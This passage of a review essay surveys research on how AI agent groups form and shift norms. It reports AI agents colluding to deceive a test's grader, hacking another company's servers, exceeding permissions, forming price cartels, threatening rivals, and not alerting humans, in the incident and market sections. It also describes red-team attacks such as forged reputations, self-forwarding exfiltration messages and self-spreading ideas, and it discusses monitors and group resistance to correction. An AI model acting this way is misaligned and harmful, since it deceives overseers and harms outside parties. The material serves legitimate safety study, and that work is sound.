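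De Marzo and colleagues' formula for majority-following shows how a false report can become true by changing what agents do. Suppose that 30 of 50 agents ask first and none has a preference of its own, but a forged list shows only 10 asking. With a majority force of 3, an agent that reads the list will ask about 3 per cent of the time. Once every agent has chosen again, almost none ask. The manipulator can then restore the true list without reversing the change, because that list now also shows that most agents don't ask. With a majority force of 0.5, 35 per cent would still ask, and the group would drift back to an even split once the true list returned.

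### One agent against a group decision

Most experiments on persuasive insiders measure a single decision. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed four GPT-4o agents at random positions on a line numbered 0 to 20. Three of them had ten rounds of messages and moves to gather at one position. The fourth was either an ordinary agent or an insider that tried to keep the others apart while appearing to cooperate.

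| Fourth agent | Runs in which the other three agreed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 95% |
| Insider with a hidden instruction | 86% |
| Insider trained by trial and error | 83% |

Each figure covers 500 runs, so the drop from 95 per cent is too large to be chance, but the gap between the two insiders could be. The effect also depended on the other agents' personalities. With two stubborn agents and one neutral one, groups agreed more often with the trained insider (96 per cent) than without it (82 per cent). The insider was trying to prevent agreement, so even a successful attack left no new norm for the others to maintain. Each run also ended after one decision.

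In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make a group of agents agree on a particular wrong answer. In their main test, two agents debated whether a request was harmful. The attacker knew only one of the two models, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, and added text to the request that was likely to make that model call it safe. The attack succeeded if both agents ended up calling the request safe.

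| Partner of the known agent | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Another Qwen2 | 99% |
| Llama 3 | 97% |
| Llama 2 | 58% |
| Mistral | 20% |
| Guanaco | 15% |
| Vicuna | 8% |

Without the added text, the pairs wrongly agreed in at most 2.5 per cent of cases. An attacker who knows one agent can therefore do nearly as well as one who knows both, but only with certain partners. The models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, and Liu and colleagues tested each request separately. They did not check whether the partner would later call similar requests safe without added text, so the wrong answers are not evidence that a norm had changed.

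### False signals of approval

Bito and colleagues made several models more likely to follow a favoured speaker by showing them endorsements from an invented history of earlier meetings. The models had no way to check this history. A forged record of approval can therefore redirect a vote. But each model voted only once, and the other participants existed only as text in its prompt, so no other agents could have kept the new behaviour going.

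False beliefs about what others approve of can also keep a group following a norm. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it in public because each thinks the others support it. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that college students overestimated how comfortable their peers were with heavy drinking.

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) built groups of 20 agents, in which 16 privately opposed a policy and 4 supported it. The opponents' instructions included reasons to think they were in the minority and a statement that they wanted to fit in. Across 100 scenarios, such as a return to the office five days a week, between 64 and 94 per cent of opponents conformed in public, depending on the model.

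YS then inserted a message from an agent that openly objected and asked whether anyone else felt the same. With GPT-4o, public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48 of the 100 scenarios. With each of the other seven models, this happened in at most 26 scenarios, and with Kimi-K2.7 in none. Once agents conform, each one accurately observes that the others appear to support the policy, and so forms a false belief about their private views.

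The false signal explains only part of the conformity. When YS removed both the misleading account of the majority and the wish to fit in, 52 to 92 per cent still conformed. YS also counted neutral statements as conforming, although a comparison with human judgements suggested that its scoring undercounted conformity overall. The test provides little evidence about whether untargeted agents would maintain a norm, because every opponent still had the false account in its instructions when the objector spoke.

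### Borrowed reputation and captured checks

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5 variants. They had weeks of shared history, a public forum, private messages and a reputation system based on votes.

In one test, the attacker manipulated a trusted agent into posting a false warning about another agent, then nudged a few others to support it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents. Agents that the attacker had never contacted joined in punishing the victim, and some agents invented further evidence. When one agent defended the victim by calling the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt", voters punished it with more downvotes than upvotes.

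This is closer to a norm than a wrong answer is, because the agents enforced the false claim on one another. But it involved one victim in one thread, and the trusted agent that started it wrote 108 of the comments. Microsoft Research does not report whether the agents later treated similar conduct by others as suspicious.

Another attack exploited the agents' habit of checking claims with other sources. Three accounts controlled by the attacker told agents about the same invented audit and named one another as independent sources who could confirm it. Many agents checked with those sources and then handed over private information, though some refused, including one that replied that "a chorus is not a credential". One agent added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions, which could have kept affecting its behaviour after the conversation ended. There is no report of how long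 any effect lasted or whether other agents copied the text.

Agents can show the same weakness even when they reach the right decision. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which reports attacks on agents with email and chat accounts, describes two agents that received an email from someone posing as their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents rightly refused to believe it, but they checked by asking the owner's chat account, which the sender had claimed was stolen. A real thief using that account would have passed the check. The agents also took each other's agreement as further support.

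Microsoft Research also tested a message that asked each recipient to send private data to the attacker and forward the request to another agent. The attacker sent it once, and it reached all six agents in the test group. They kept passing it around for more than twelve minutes, until they reached limits on how many actions they could take. Five of the six had received it only from other agents, so the behaviour spread to agents the attacker had not contacted. But each agent was responding to a message it had just received, and there is no evidence from the test that they would have kept sending private data once the message stopped arriving.

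### Ideas that agents write into memory

A message can have a lasting effect if an agent saves it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on to others. They used another language model to develop persuasive versions of harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, and harmful ones, such as the belief that AI systems should dominate humans.

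In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project. One had the idea from the start and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as converted only if it clearly advocated the idea in its memory file by the end. Agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash often adopted the belief in AI dominance, while those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. The harmless ideas spread more widely.

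Some Gemini converts discussed isolating or "purging" colleagues that had not joined, including in pairs where neither agent had started with the idea. These discussions are the closest these experiments came to a manipulated norm backed by sanctions. The original carrier stayed for the whole run, so the experiment did not test whether the group would have kept the belief without it. When the carrier could reach only one other agent, the idea spread much less.

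The second experiment removed the original carrier after the first step. An agent carrying the idea talked to a new agent, and the program then erased their conversation, leaving only the files. If the new agent's files contained the idea and instructions to spread it, that agent talked to another new agent, and so on. Some ideas survived ten steps, carried almost entirely by agents that the researchers never targeted.

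This is good evidence that untargeted agents can transmit an idea, but weaker evidence that they maintain a norm. Each agent ran only once more, to meet newcomers, and nobody rewarded or punished it for keeping the idea. The chain also ran in only one direction, so it did not test whether an idea could persist among agents that meet repeatedly and remember different things.

An agent was much more likely to pass the idea on if it had saved it in its identity file, which the program inserted into the agent's instructions at the start of every session. In tests with ideas that called for a specific action, such as leaving an advertisement in a file, agents that had saved the idea in the identity file passed it on in 55 per cent of attempts. Agents that had saved it elsewhere did so in 17 per cent, mostly because they never brought it up again.

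Papadopoulos and colleagues note that if each meeting passes on an idea with probability *p*, the idea tends to grow when each carrier meets more than 1/*p* new agents. Two meetings per carrier are enough when *p* is 55 per cent, but six are needed when it is 17 per cent.

The content of the messages often changed as agents passed them on. One message about American dominance became a remark about the agents' dependence on their computer systems. Another, about the rights of AI systems, lost its position on rights but kept the call to continue the chain. These weakened versions spread about as well as versions that kept their content. A manipulator can therefore start a tradition but lose control of what it requires. Asking agents to copy the text word for word reduced these changes.

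### One shared file

Each agent in the chain had its own files, so agents had to be persuaded of the idea one at a time. A file that many agents read does not have this limit. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) distinguishes spread between agents from spread through a shared environment, such as a code repository, where one harmful feature can affect every agent working in it.

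*Agents of Chaos* describes a small case in which someone altered a shared "constitution" that an agent relied on. The agent's behaviour changed, and it passed the document on to other agents without being asked. The case shows that an altered rule can spread beyond the first agent to read it. It does not show that the other agents enforced the rule, or that they would have kept following it if someone had restored the original text. Agents that simply obey whatever the file contains will return to their old behaviour once the original text is back.

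### What a brief warning did

Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to agents' standing instructions, warning them about ideas that promote their own spread. In the tests with specific actions, transmission stopped completely. They then tried to develop ideas that could get past the warning, using Claude Haiku 4.5. None of more than 150 versions spread beyond the first new agent. Occasionally that agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the idea on, so the warning was better at preventing spread than at preventing a single bad act. Some warned agents even persuaded the agent carrying the idea to remove it from its own files.

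Transmission also fell when agents had a task to do, because they often forgot to mention the idea, and when they believed they were on a social network, because they became more suspicious. Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and found about 2,000 posts meant to start this kind of spread. The most prominent campaign asked agents to post in a particular forum and repeat the request. Seven accounts that posted in step produced most of the traffic. Some other agents complied, but they did not sustain the campaign, and activity soon died out when the seven stopped. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, possibly with help from people who had taken an interest in it.

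### Protective norms can spread the same way

In the clearest report of untargeted agents adopting a new norm, the norm was helpful. After the attacks on Microsoft Research's platform, a few agents began posting warnings, and one wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post. Other agents later repeated the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and new agents adopted the more cautious habits before anyone had attacked them. The report includes no figures and no comparison with a similar network without the manifesto, so other changes on the platform may have contributed.

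In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents named Doug and Mira received the same request to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later read each other's summaries, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like part of an attempt to deceive them, and Mira promised to stop complying with such requests. No one tested whether Mira kept the promise. There is reason to doubt it, since another agent in the same study announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding but kept replying.

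### Associations with no visible meaning

A person reading any of these messages could have found something to object to. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied a kind of influence that is harder to see. Language models have accidental associations between unrelated things, so a model prompted to love a certain number may also become more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers prompted one agent to love such a number and let it talk to a second agent, which talked to a third, and so on along a chain of six. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

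Talking about any number could change the agents' answers, so the fairest comparison is with random numbers. The table shows how much more often, on average, agents running on Qwen2.5-7B named the lion after conversations about the associated numbers than after those about random ones.

| Agent's place in the chain | Increase over random numbers |
|---|---|
| 1 (manipulated) | 20.2 times |
| 2 | 6.3 times |
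| 3 | 5.0 times |
| 4 | 3.3 times |
| 5 | 2.0 times |
| 6 | 2.1 times |

The researchers tested ten animals. The third agent showed a statistically significant increase for nearly all of them, but the sixth did for only three.

Weckbecker and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they tested truthfulness. In a chain of three agents, the last one answered 74.2 per cent of questions correctly after conversations about numbers associated with more truthful answers, and 73.8 per cent after conversations about numbers associated with less truthful ones. By comparison, an openly harmful instruction lowered a single agent's score from 78.7 to 63.4 per cent.

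The later agents in these chains picked up the bias without being targeted directly. But the researchers questioned them while the conversation was still in their context and did not check whether the bias remained afterwards. The agents' preferences shifted, but no agent reacted to another's choice of animal, so the shift was not a norm. The associations also differ between models, so in a mixed population, an agent running on another model might pass the number along without acquiring the bias.

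Anderson considers this route much harder to filter than ideas that spread openly. That seems right, because a monitor looking for harmful content would find only agents discussing a number. It is also unclear whether warning agents about self-spreading ideas would help, since they may not recognise a chat about numbers as an example. However, the effects measured so far are small and weaken as they pass from agent to agent.

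A bias that enters through shared training may not fade, because every copy of the model starts with it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model trained on apparently meaningless data from a biased model can acquire the same bias. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) warns that developers who build multi-agent systems on data from other models may be unable to trace such a bias to its source.

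Even a very small bias could then matter. In Tanaka's formula, a bias of a quarter of a percentage point can be enough to decide nearly every run among 200 agents. That is smaller than the 0.4-point difference in truthfulness, which few developers would notice in a test of one model. But the formula applies to arbitrary labels, and agents with a reason to prefer the other option might resist. Researchers could test this by planting a slight bias in a model through its training data, then comparing the norms that groups of the altered and unaltered models form.

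## How agents shift norms without an outside attacker

A population can change its norms even if nobody attacks it or tampers with its training. For example, three internal processes could weaken the earlier invented refund agents' norm of asking a human before paying out more than $100.

In drift, small changes add up to a result that no agent aimed for. One agent treats $105 as close enough to the limit, then another copies $105 and stretches it to $110. In selection, behaviours that score well or spread easily become more common because developers keep the agents that show them or other agents copy them. In strategic shaping, an agent acts so that others will adopt a norm that suits it. For example, an agent that shares a question queue with its colleagues might tell them that asking is a waste of time so that its own questions are answered sooner.

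All three processes could leave every agent paying large refunds without asking, so the final state can't show which one was at work. Researchers can find out by tracking how the agents' behavior changed over time, or by running an experiment that interrupts one process and leaves the others alone.

| Process | What the records would show | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Many small steps, often in different directions in different runs | Restoring the original rule at regular intervals |
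| Selection | A behaviour grows in line with how well it scores or how often agents copy it | Choosing at random which agents and behaviours continue |
| Strategic shaping | An agent accepts a loss that makes sense only if others change | Hiding its actions from the others, and telling it so |

Selection can change how a population behaves even if no individual agent changes. Suppose that 10 per cent of the refund agents never ask, and that at each update developers are 1.2 times as likely to keep one of these agents as one that asks. After ten updates, 41 per cent of the population never asks. Drift can look like selection if the agents share a bias, because every run moves in the same direction, as when Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q for M.

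### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that tampered with a test's scoring in July 2026 also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and two of its researchers wrote the report with one from Redwood Research.

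OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which each was meant to work alone. The instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks can't be solved that way. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted on what had become a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part.

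Agents on the board often acknowledged in their reasoning that what they were doing was not allowed, but hundreds of them still worked together to deceive the program they thought would grade them. They also developed rules among themselves that let an agent own a shared file, put a hold on changes to it or veto another agent's plan. One agent asked the board for consent to email a real person and request access to some data. Another vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate someone outside the test, and the first agent obeyed.

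The rules did not always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Another found that someone had ignored its hold and decided to undo the change and post a veto. Reactions like this would make the board's rules social norms, but METR describes single cases and does not measure how often agents enforced the rules.

The attack began after agents found Hugging Face passwords and keys that people had left exposed online. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and another repeated the method and posted it. METR followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. The share of these agents taking part rose that day from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent, although some may have joined only briefly. About 700 agents joined in total.

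Ethical doubts rarely stopped the agents. One recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

### Did peers cause the attack or excuse it?

The remark about peers suggests that seeing others attack made an agent more willing to attack. But Anderson suggests that peers may only have helped an agent justify what it was already doing, because it was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

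OpenAI's technical report on the incident supports the first half of that argument. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. Because the board attracted persistent agents with very hard tasks, simply comparing agents that used the board with those that didn't would exaggerate the influence of peers.

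But a prior inclination to cheat can't explain the timing. The 533 agents were already on the board and mostly trying to cheat, yet most did not attack Hugging Face until one agent had found a way in and another had shared it. Peers supplied the passwords, the method and often the assignments. In that practical sense they helped cause the attack, which few agents could have carried out alone.

It is much less certain whether peers also changed what agents thought acceptable. METR classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives.

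| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grading program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The table has no category for agents that joined simply because others had, so it can't show how common that reason was. The classification is also rough. It was done by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR had no time to check it in detail. OpenAI describes messages between agents as having "caused" models to deviate from their goal, but its report doesn't compare these models with agents that had the same tools and saw no peers using them.

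In the reward-hacking experiments described earlier, agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, so it is plausible that peers' behaviour affects agents' judgement. A direct test would give agents impossible tasks and one of two boards. Both boards would contain the same working method for attacking a simulated system, but only one would show other agents using it. If more agents attacked after seeing that board, their peers' example had influenced them beyond giving them the method. Repeating the test with solvable tasks would show how much this effect depends on agents already being inclined to cheat.

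### How training may have selected the behaviour

Agents were already using improvised message boards before the attack. According to OpenAI, agents in training had begun leaving notes in shared systems by May. Some first wrote them as a memory aid or to see how a system worked. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and started asking for help.

Nobody seems to have planned this, but training then rewarded some of the agents that did it. OpenAI reviewed one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents passing on data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The rise is consistent with selection, but it doesn't prove that the rewards caused it. Repeating the run without rewarding answers that agents got from each other would be a better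 test.

OpenAI believes that the behaviour grew out of legitimate training, in which agents learned to divide work through an approved tool. The behaviour may not be limited to one company. Anderson points out that copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission, through public code repositories, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

On 6 July, two days before the main board appeared, OpenAI replaced the system that held an earlier board, which erased that board's messages. Agents soon built two new boards, and METR found that the agent behind the larger one did not know about the other. Erasing a shared memory removes the conventions recorded there, but agents can rebuild those conventions if the habits behind them came from training.

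### Prices that stay high

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues studied pricing algorithms that kept prices high by punishing undercutting. These algorithms are an older example of agents reaching a harmful norm through rewards alone. Unlike those algorithms, language models start with some knowledge of markets and can talk to one another.

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave three seller agents identical goods that cost 10 to supply. In each of ten rounds, every seller set a price and could send the others a message. The cheapest seller made the sale, and sellers that tied for the lowest price split the profit.

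If all three sellers charge 15, each earns 5/3 = 1.67 per round. A seller that drops to 14 wins the whole sale and earns 4, a gain of 2.33. But if the others respond by selling at cost for two rounds, the seller loses 2 × 1.67 = 3.33, more than it gained. The threat of a short price war is therefore enough to keep prices at 15, except near the end of the game, when too few rounds remain for retaliation.

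None of the prompts mentioned collusion. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices rose gradually or stayed at 15 or above.

| Prompt | Collusive runs |
|---|---|
| Rules and the goal of maximising profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, with advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same advice, with a patient, reward-seeking personality | 3 of 5 |

Huang and colleagues suspect that collusion will become more likely as agents grow more capable and human-like. Five runs per prompt are too few to support this, because even if the second and third prompts had the same effect, all three collusive runs would fall under the third by chance about one time in twelve.

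The experiment also doesn't test whether sellers punish undercutting, which would be the most important evidence of a norm. Huang and colleagues define collusion as high joint profits and responses that deter undercutting, but they count cases using only prices. Three sellers might charge 15 because each independently thinks it a sensible price. The researchers could check by forcing one seller to undercut for a single round and seeing whether the others punish it and then return to the high price. They call the collusion tacit, but the sellers could send messages, so the sellers may also have agreed on prices openly.

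Anderson recounts that Claude agents formed illegal cartels, lied and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anthropic traced the behaviour to business training and to training meant to help Claude resist exploitation by hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of the training for Claude Opus 4.8.

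Huang and colleagues also found alliances in a contest for computing time. Agents A, B and C each had a six-hour job followed by a four-hour one, and had to share 20 cheap hours. An agent that finished a job could move one other agent to the front of the queue. Once A and C have finished their first jobs, eight cheap hours remain, exactly enough for their second jobs. But B is next in line, and if it goes first, neither A nor C can afford to finish. C can prevent this by moving A ahead of B, but C gains only if A then moves C ahead of B in return.

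In four of six trials, A moved C forward after its first job, and A never chose B. C moved A forward in four trials, once explaining, "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance." When favours were free, A and C tended to use up all the cheap time, and B failed to finish. A fee of $80 per favour made the alliance temporary. The agents were trying to influence one another, but a few favours between two agents are not yet a norm. A may also not have avoided B deliberately, since B was already next in the queue.

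### Do lasting groups become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that groups of agents acting without permission will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that formed them. His three-part argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on how such groups could indirectly lead to an AI takeover.

1. **Formation.** An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources than it has, so it has more reason to recruit others.
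2. **Drift.** If agents in a group sometimes acquire new goals, those with ambitious goals will try harder to spread them.
3. **Selection.** When developers or accidents break up groups, the most persistent and best hidden survive, and Anderson expects these to be the more ambitious ones.

The incident fits the first part in one respect, since agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck. But they got stuck because their tasks were impossible, and they had no ambitious goal beyond passing a test. Anderson expects that as agents improve, only the ambitious ones will still get stuck. That holds for tasks that are merely hard, but even a very capable agent can't complete a broken task, so one could bring together a large group of agents that are only trying to finish it.

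Drift depends on how readily other agents accept a goal, as well as on how hard its holders try to spread it. If an agent with an ambitious goal approaches ten others and persuades 5 per cent of them, it wins 0.5 converts on average. An agent with a modest goal that approaches three and persuades 40 per cent would win 1.2, so only the modest goal would spread. Anderson acknowledges that nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread better once the number of attempts is taken into account. Papadopoulos and colleagues' results suggest that they do not, since harmless ideas spread more widely than the belief in AI dominance. On the message board, too, the goal remained to pass the test.

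Anderson's evidence for selection is that agents rebuilt the board after OpenAI had erased it. But the agents that built the main board were new, and their training and impossible tasks are enough to explain why they built it, without an ambitious group surviving in hiding. His concern that records of such incidents will enter later training data is stronger, because it doesn't depend on any group surviving.

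A group of agents can become more dangerous without adopting a more ambitious goal, as this one did when its methods became more ambitious. Agents that wanted to pass a test ended up seeking control of another company's servers, and two thirds of the 100 joiners whose motives METR classified showed a broader interest in infrastructure or passwords.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

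A group of agents might also resist human control even if each member would accept it when acting alone. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives one reason why an agent might allow this. In its model, the agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off.

Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 10 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, and a person who knows the true value allows the action only when it is good, the average is 6 points (0.6 × 10). An agent that is unsure what people want therefore does best by waiting, if it trusts their judgement enough.

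*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends this to several agents. In its opening example, two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each cell gives the first system's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **First waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **First is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

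If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it would wait. If both are on, both waiting is stable and gives each system 6. Both acting is also stable, even though it gives each system only 3, because a system that switched to waiting while the other acted would get 2.

This has the same structure as the choice between two restaurants. If the first system thinks the second will act with probability *p*, acting is worth 4 − *p* and waiting is worth 6 − 4*p*, so it should act only if *p* is above two thirds. Waiting for approval is therefore a convention that lasts as long as each system expects the other to wait. A false report that the other has stopped waiting could end the convention.

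The two countries in this example have competing interests, but Agrawal and colleagues show that the problem can arise even when both agents and the human receive the same payoff. If the effect of two actions together is the sum of their separate effects, agents that individually accept correction also accept it as a group. Otherwise, the group can fail to accept it. For example, closing either of two roads for repairs may do little harm, while closing both cuts off a town.

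These results are mathematical and do not come from tests of real models. They also use a strict definition, under which a group fails if it has even one stable outcome in which an agent prefers not to wait. The two cyber systems fail by this definition, although they might well settle on waiting. The theory therefore shows that collective resistance is possible, but not how likely it is.

The July incident is only weak evidence of how agents would weigh a message board against human authority. Some agents with concerns raised them on the board instead of with a person, and treated the board as a reasonable authority. But OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until 20 July, a week after it ended, so the agents never had to choose between the board and a human order to stop.

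### Evidence that agents shape norms on purpose

The clearest case of an agent deliberately introducing a convention comes from the same message board, and it was harmless in itself. By 10 July the message list had grown so long that it was hard to use. One agent thought of creating a separate mailbox for its replies. According to METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, it noted that this was not the existing convention and considered introducing a new one. It then created the mailbox and asked others to use it.

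One agent set up a mailbox to start a convention. Another agent had set one up some hours earlier, but nobody had ever posted in it. This time the idea caught on. A similar mailbox appeared about eight hours after the second one, and within minutes another agent had inspected it and copied the format. METR counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes by 13 July. The first agents may have had the idea independently, so it isn't certain how much of the spread began with the agent that wanted to start a convention.

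Agents also tried to change the rules about whom to trust. After some mistaken identities on the board, one agent announced that some approvals would need a cryptographic signature, a code that shows who wrote a message. At least 19 agents published the keys needed for this, though one agent acted on a signature without checking it. Agents that found the board later took up the practice, so it outlasted many of the agents that started it.

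Both changes benefited nearly everyone on the board, so agents had good reason to copy them. Pressuring other agents to sacrifice their own tasks is closer to shaping a norm for one's own benefit. Some experiments could help the whole group to cheat but would probably ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to postpone it. Another told it that the result would save "hundreds" and asked it to honour its commitment. The first agent weighed fairness against its remaining chances and apparently went ahead. The second agent had appealed to a norm of keeping promises that the first already accepted, rather than creating a new one.

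Agents can also try to impose a convention by force. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents conflicting goals in a shared software project, such as converting the code to different programming languages. The agents often tried to shut one another down, and some used malicious programs that copied themselves. A shared project's programming language is a convention, but the researchers created the conflict, and the agents were disabling their rivals more than changing their preferences.

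Only a few cases, therefore, show agents deliberately shaping norms. None of those few cases shows an agent establishing a norm that benefits it at the others' expense and that the others then enforce. There is far more evidence of agents copying one another and pursuing rewards.

A modified naming game could test whether an agent is trying to shape the norm. Researchers would start a group on the name M and promise one agent a bonus whenever two other agents agree on Q. Saying Q would lose that agent points in its own meetings, so it would make sense only as a way of changing the others. In half the runs, the program would delete the agent's choices from its partners' memories, and the agent would know this. An agent trying to shape the norm should say Q only when its partners will remember it, while one that copies the majority or seeks points for matching should say M in both conditions.

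## How AI agents change norms in groups that include people

Experiments on norms among AI agents usually exclude people, but deployed agents share forums, markets and workplaces with people. In these mixed groups, either may adopt the other's habits.

### Describing one picture for forty rounds

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that recruited 127 people from universities in China to play a game in groups of 24. Some groups also included agents running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Every player saw the same tangram, a figure made of seven flat pieces, which players could see as a sitting rabbit or an arrangement of triangles.

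In each of 40 rounds, a program paired the players at random. Each player wrote one English sentence describing the figure, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. People earned more money for higher scores, and the agents were prompted to maximise their points. People knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents there were, if any.

Final agreement in the table is the average similarity between the players' last sentences, taken over every possible pair.

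| Agents | People | Final agreement | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 | Agents, though this could be chance |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.53 | People |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.73 | People |

The groups with 3 and 18 agents agreed about equally well, but on different words. The words that lasted included "rabbit" and "sit" with 3 agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" with 18. With 18 agents, people also said they agreed less with the group's final description.

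Chen and colleagues say that a low share of agents speeds up agreement, but they measured how similar the sentences were at the end, not how quickly the group agreed.

The pattern across the five shares is also uncertain, because the number of participants implies only one group for each share. Significance tests don't solve this, because the 24 players influence one another and so aren't independent trials. Part of the recovery at 75 per cent may come from how the score is calculated. At that share, 18 of the 24 players are agents, so 153 of the 276 possible pairs consist of two agents, and copies of one model describe the figure similarly even before they interact with anyone.

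A smaller experiment shows how much single runs can mislead. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) had participants on a 25-position grid pass on and revise statements about whether red meat causes disease. They ran one half-human, half-AI network, which ended at 0.20 on a polarisation scale from 0 to 1, and one all-human network, which ended at 0.45. The mixed network's lower score seems to contradict the weak agreement in Chen and colleagues' half-and-half group, but the gap between the two networks could be due to chance. The uncertainty range for the study's 21 all-AI runs implies that a single run typically differed from the average by about 0.3, which is more than that gap.

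### How small adjustments add up

Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' influence to two differences between agents and people. Agents start out more alike than people do because they have the same training. Agents also change less. In the first 20 rounds, they adopted less of their partners' wording than people did.

Each adjustment makes sense to the person who makes it. Someone who writes about a rabbit gets a low score when their partner writes about triangles, and moving closer to the partner's wording should raise their score next time. If people adjust more than agents do, the group ends up closer to where the agents began, even though nobody argues or applies pressure.

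A simplified calculation shows why the share of agents matters. Suppose that when a person meets an agent, the person moves twice as far towards the agent's way of describing the figure as the agent moves towards the person's. If a share *p* of the players are agents, people meet agents in proportion to *p*, and agents meet people in proportion to 1 − *p*. The group then settles at this fraction of the distance from the people's starting point to the agents':

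2*p* / [2*p* + (1 − *p*)]

If each agent has twice as much influence as each person, the group's descriptions move 22 per cent of the way from the people's to the agents' when an eighth of the players are agents, 50 per cent when a third are, and 86 per cent when three quarters are. The factor of two is invented, and real descriptions don't blend this smoothly. A description halfway between "a rabbit" and a list of triangles wouldn't be useful, which may be why agreement was weak in the groups with 8 and 12 agents.

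The same reasoning may explain why three agents did not redirect the group. Each person met an agent in about 5 of the 40 rounds, while each agent met people in about 37, so the agents had much more reason to adapt than the people did. Chen and colleagues think the agents still helped by standardising the words people used, without changing the idea those words expressed.

Their analysis of where the final descriptions came from supports this distinction between words and ideas. They scored the agents' contribution, with 50 per cent meaning that agents and people contributed equally per head. In the group with 8 agents, the score was 61 per cent for words but about 36 per cent for ideas. In the group with 18 agents, the score for ideas was 100 per cent.

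In further groups with 8 agents, agents told to keep their wording stable had more influence over ideas, but the group's agreement fell by about 10 per cent. Agents told to imitate their partners had less influence over ideas, and agreement did not change significantly. An agent that never adapts may therefore fail to get people to follow it, although committed minorities have overturned established conventions in human groups.

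After the game, people were also less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it, but more willing if it resembled what the rest of the group was writing. As the share of agents rises, the agents' wording becomes the group's usual wording, so people's tendency to conform increasingly leads them to copy the agents. With 18 agents, the reluctance to copy an AI disappeared, but that group included only six people.

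The experiment used one figure and one family of models, and no player had a reason to care which description won. Most participants were probably writing in a second language, which may have made them more likely to borrow an agent's wording.

### Faking a consensus

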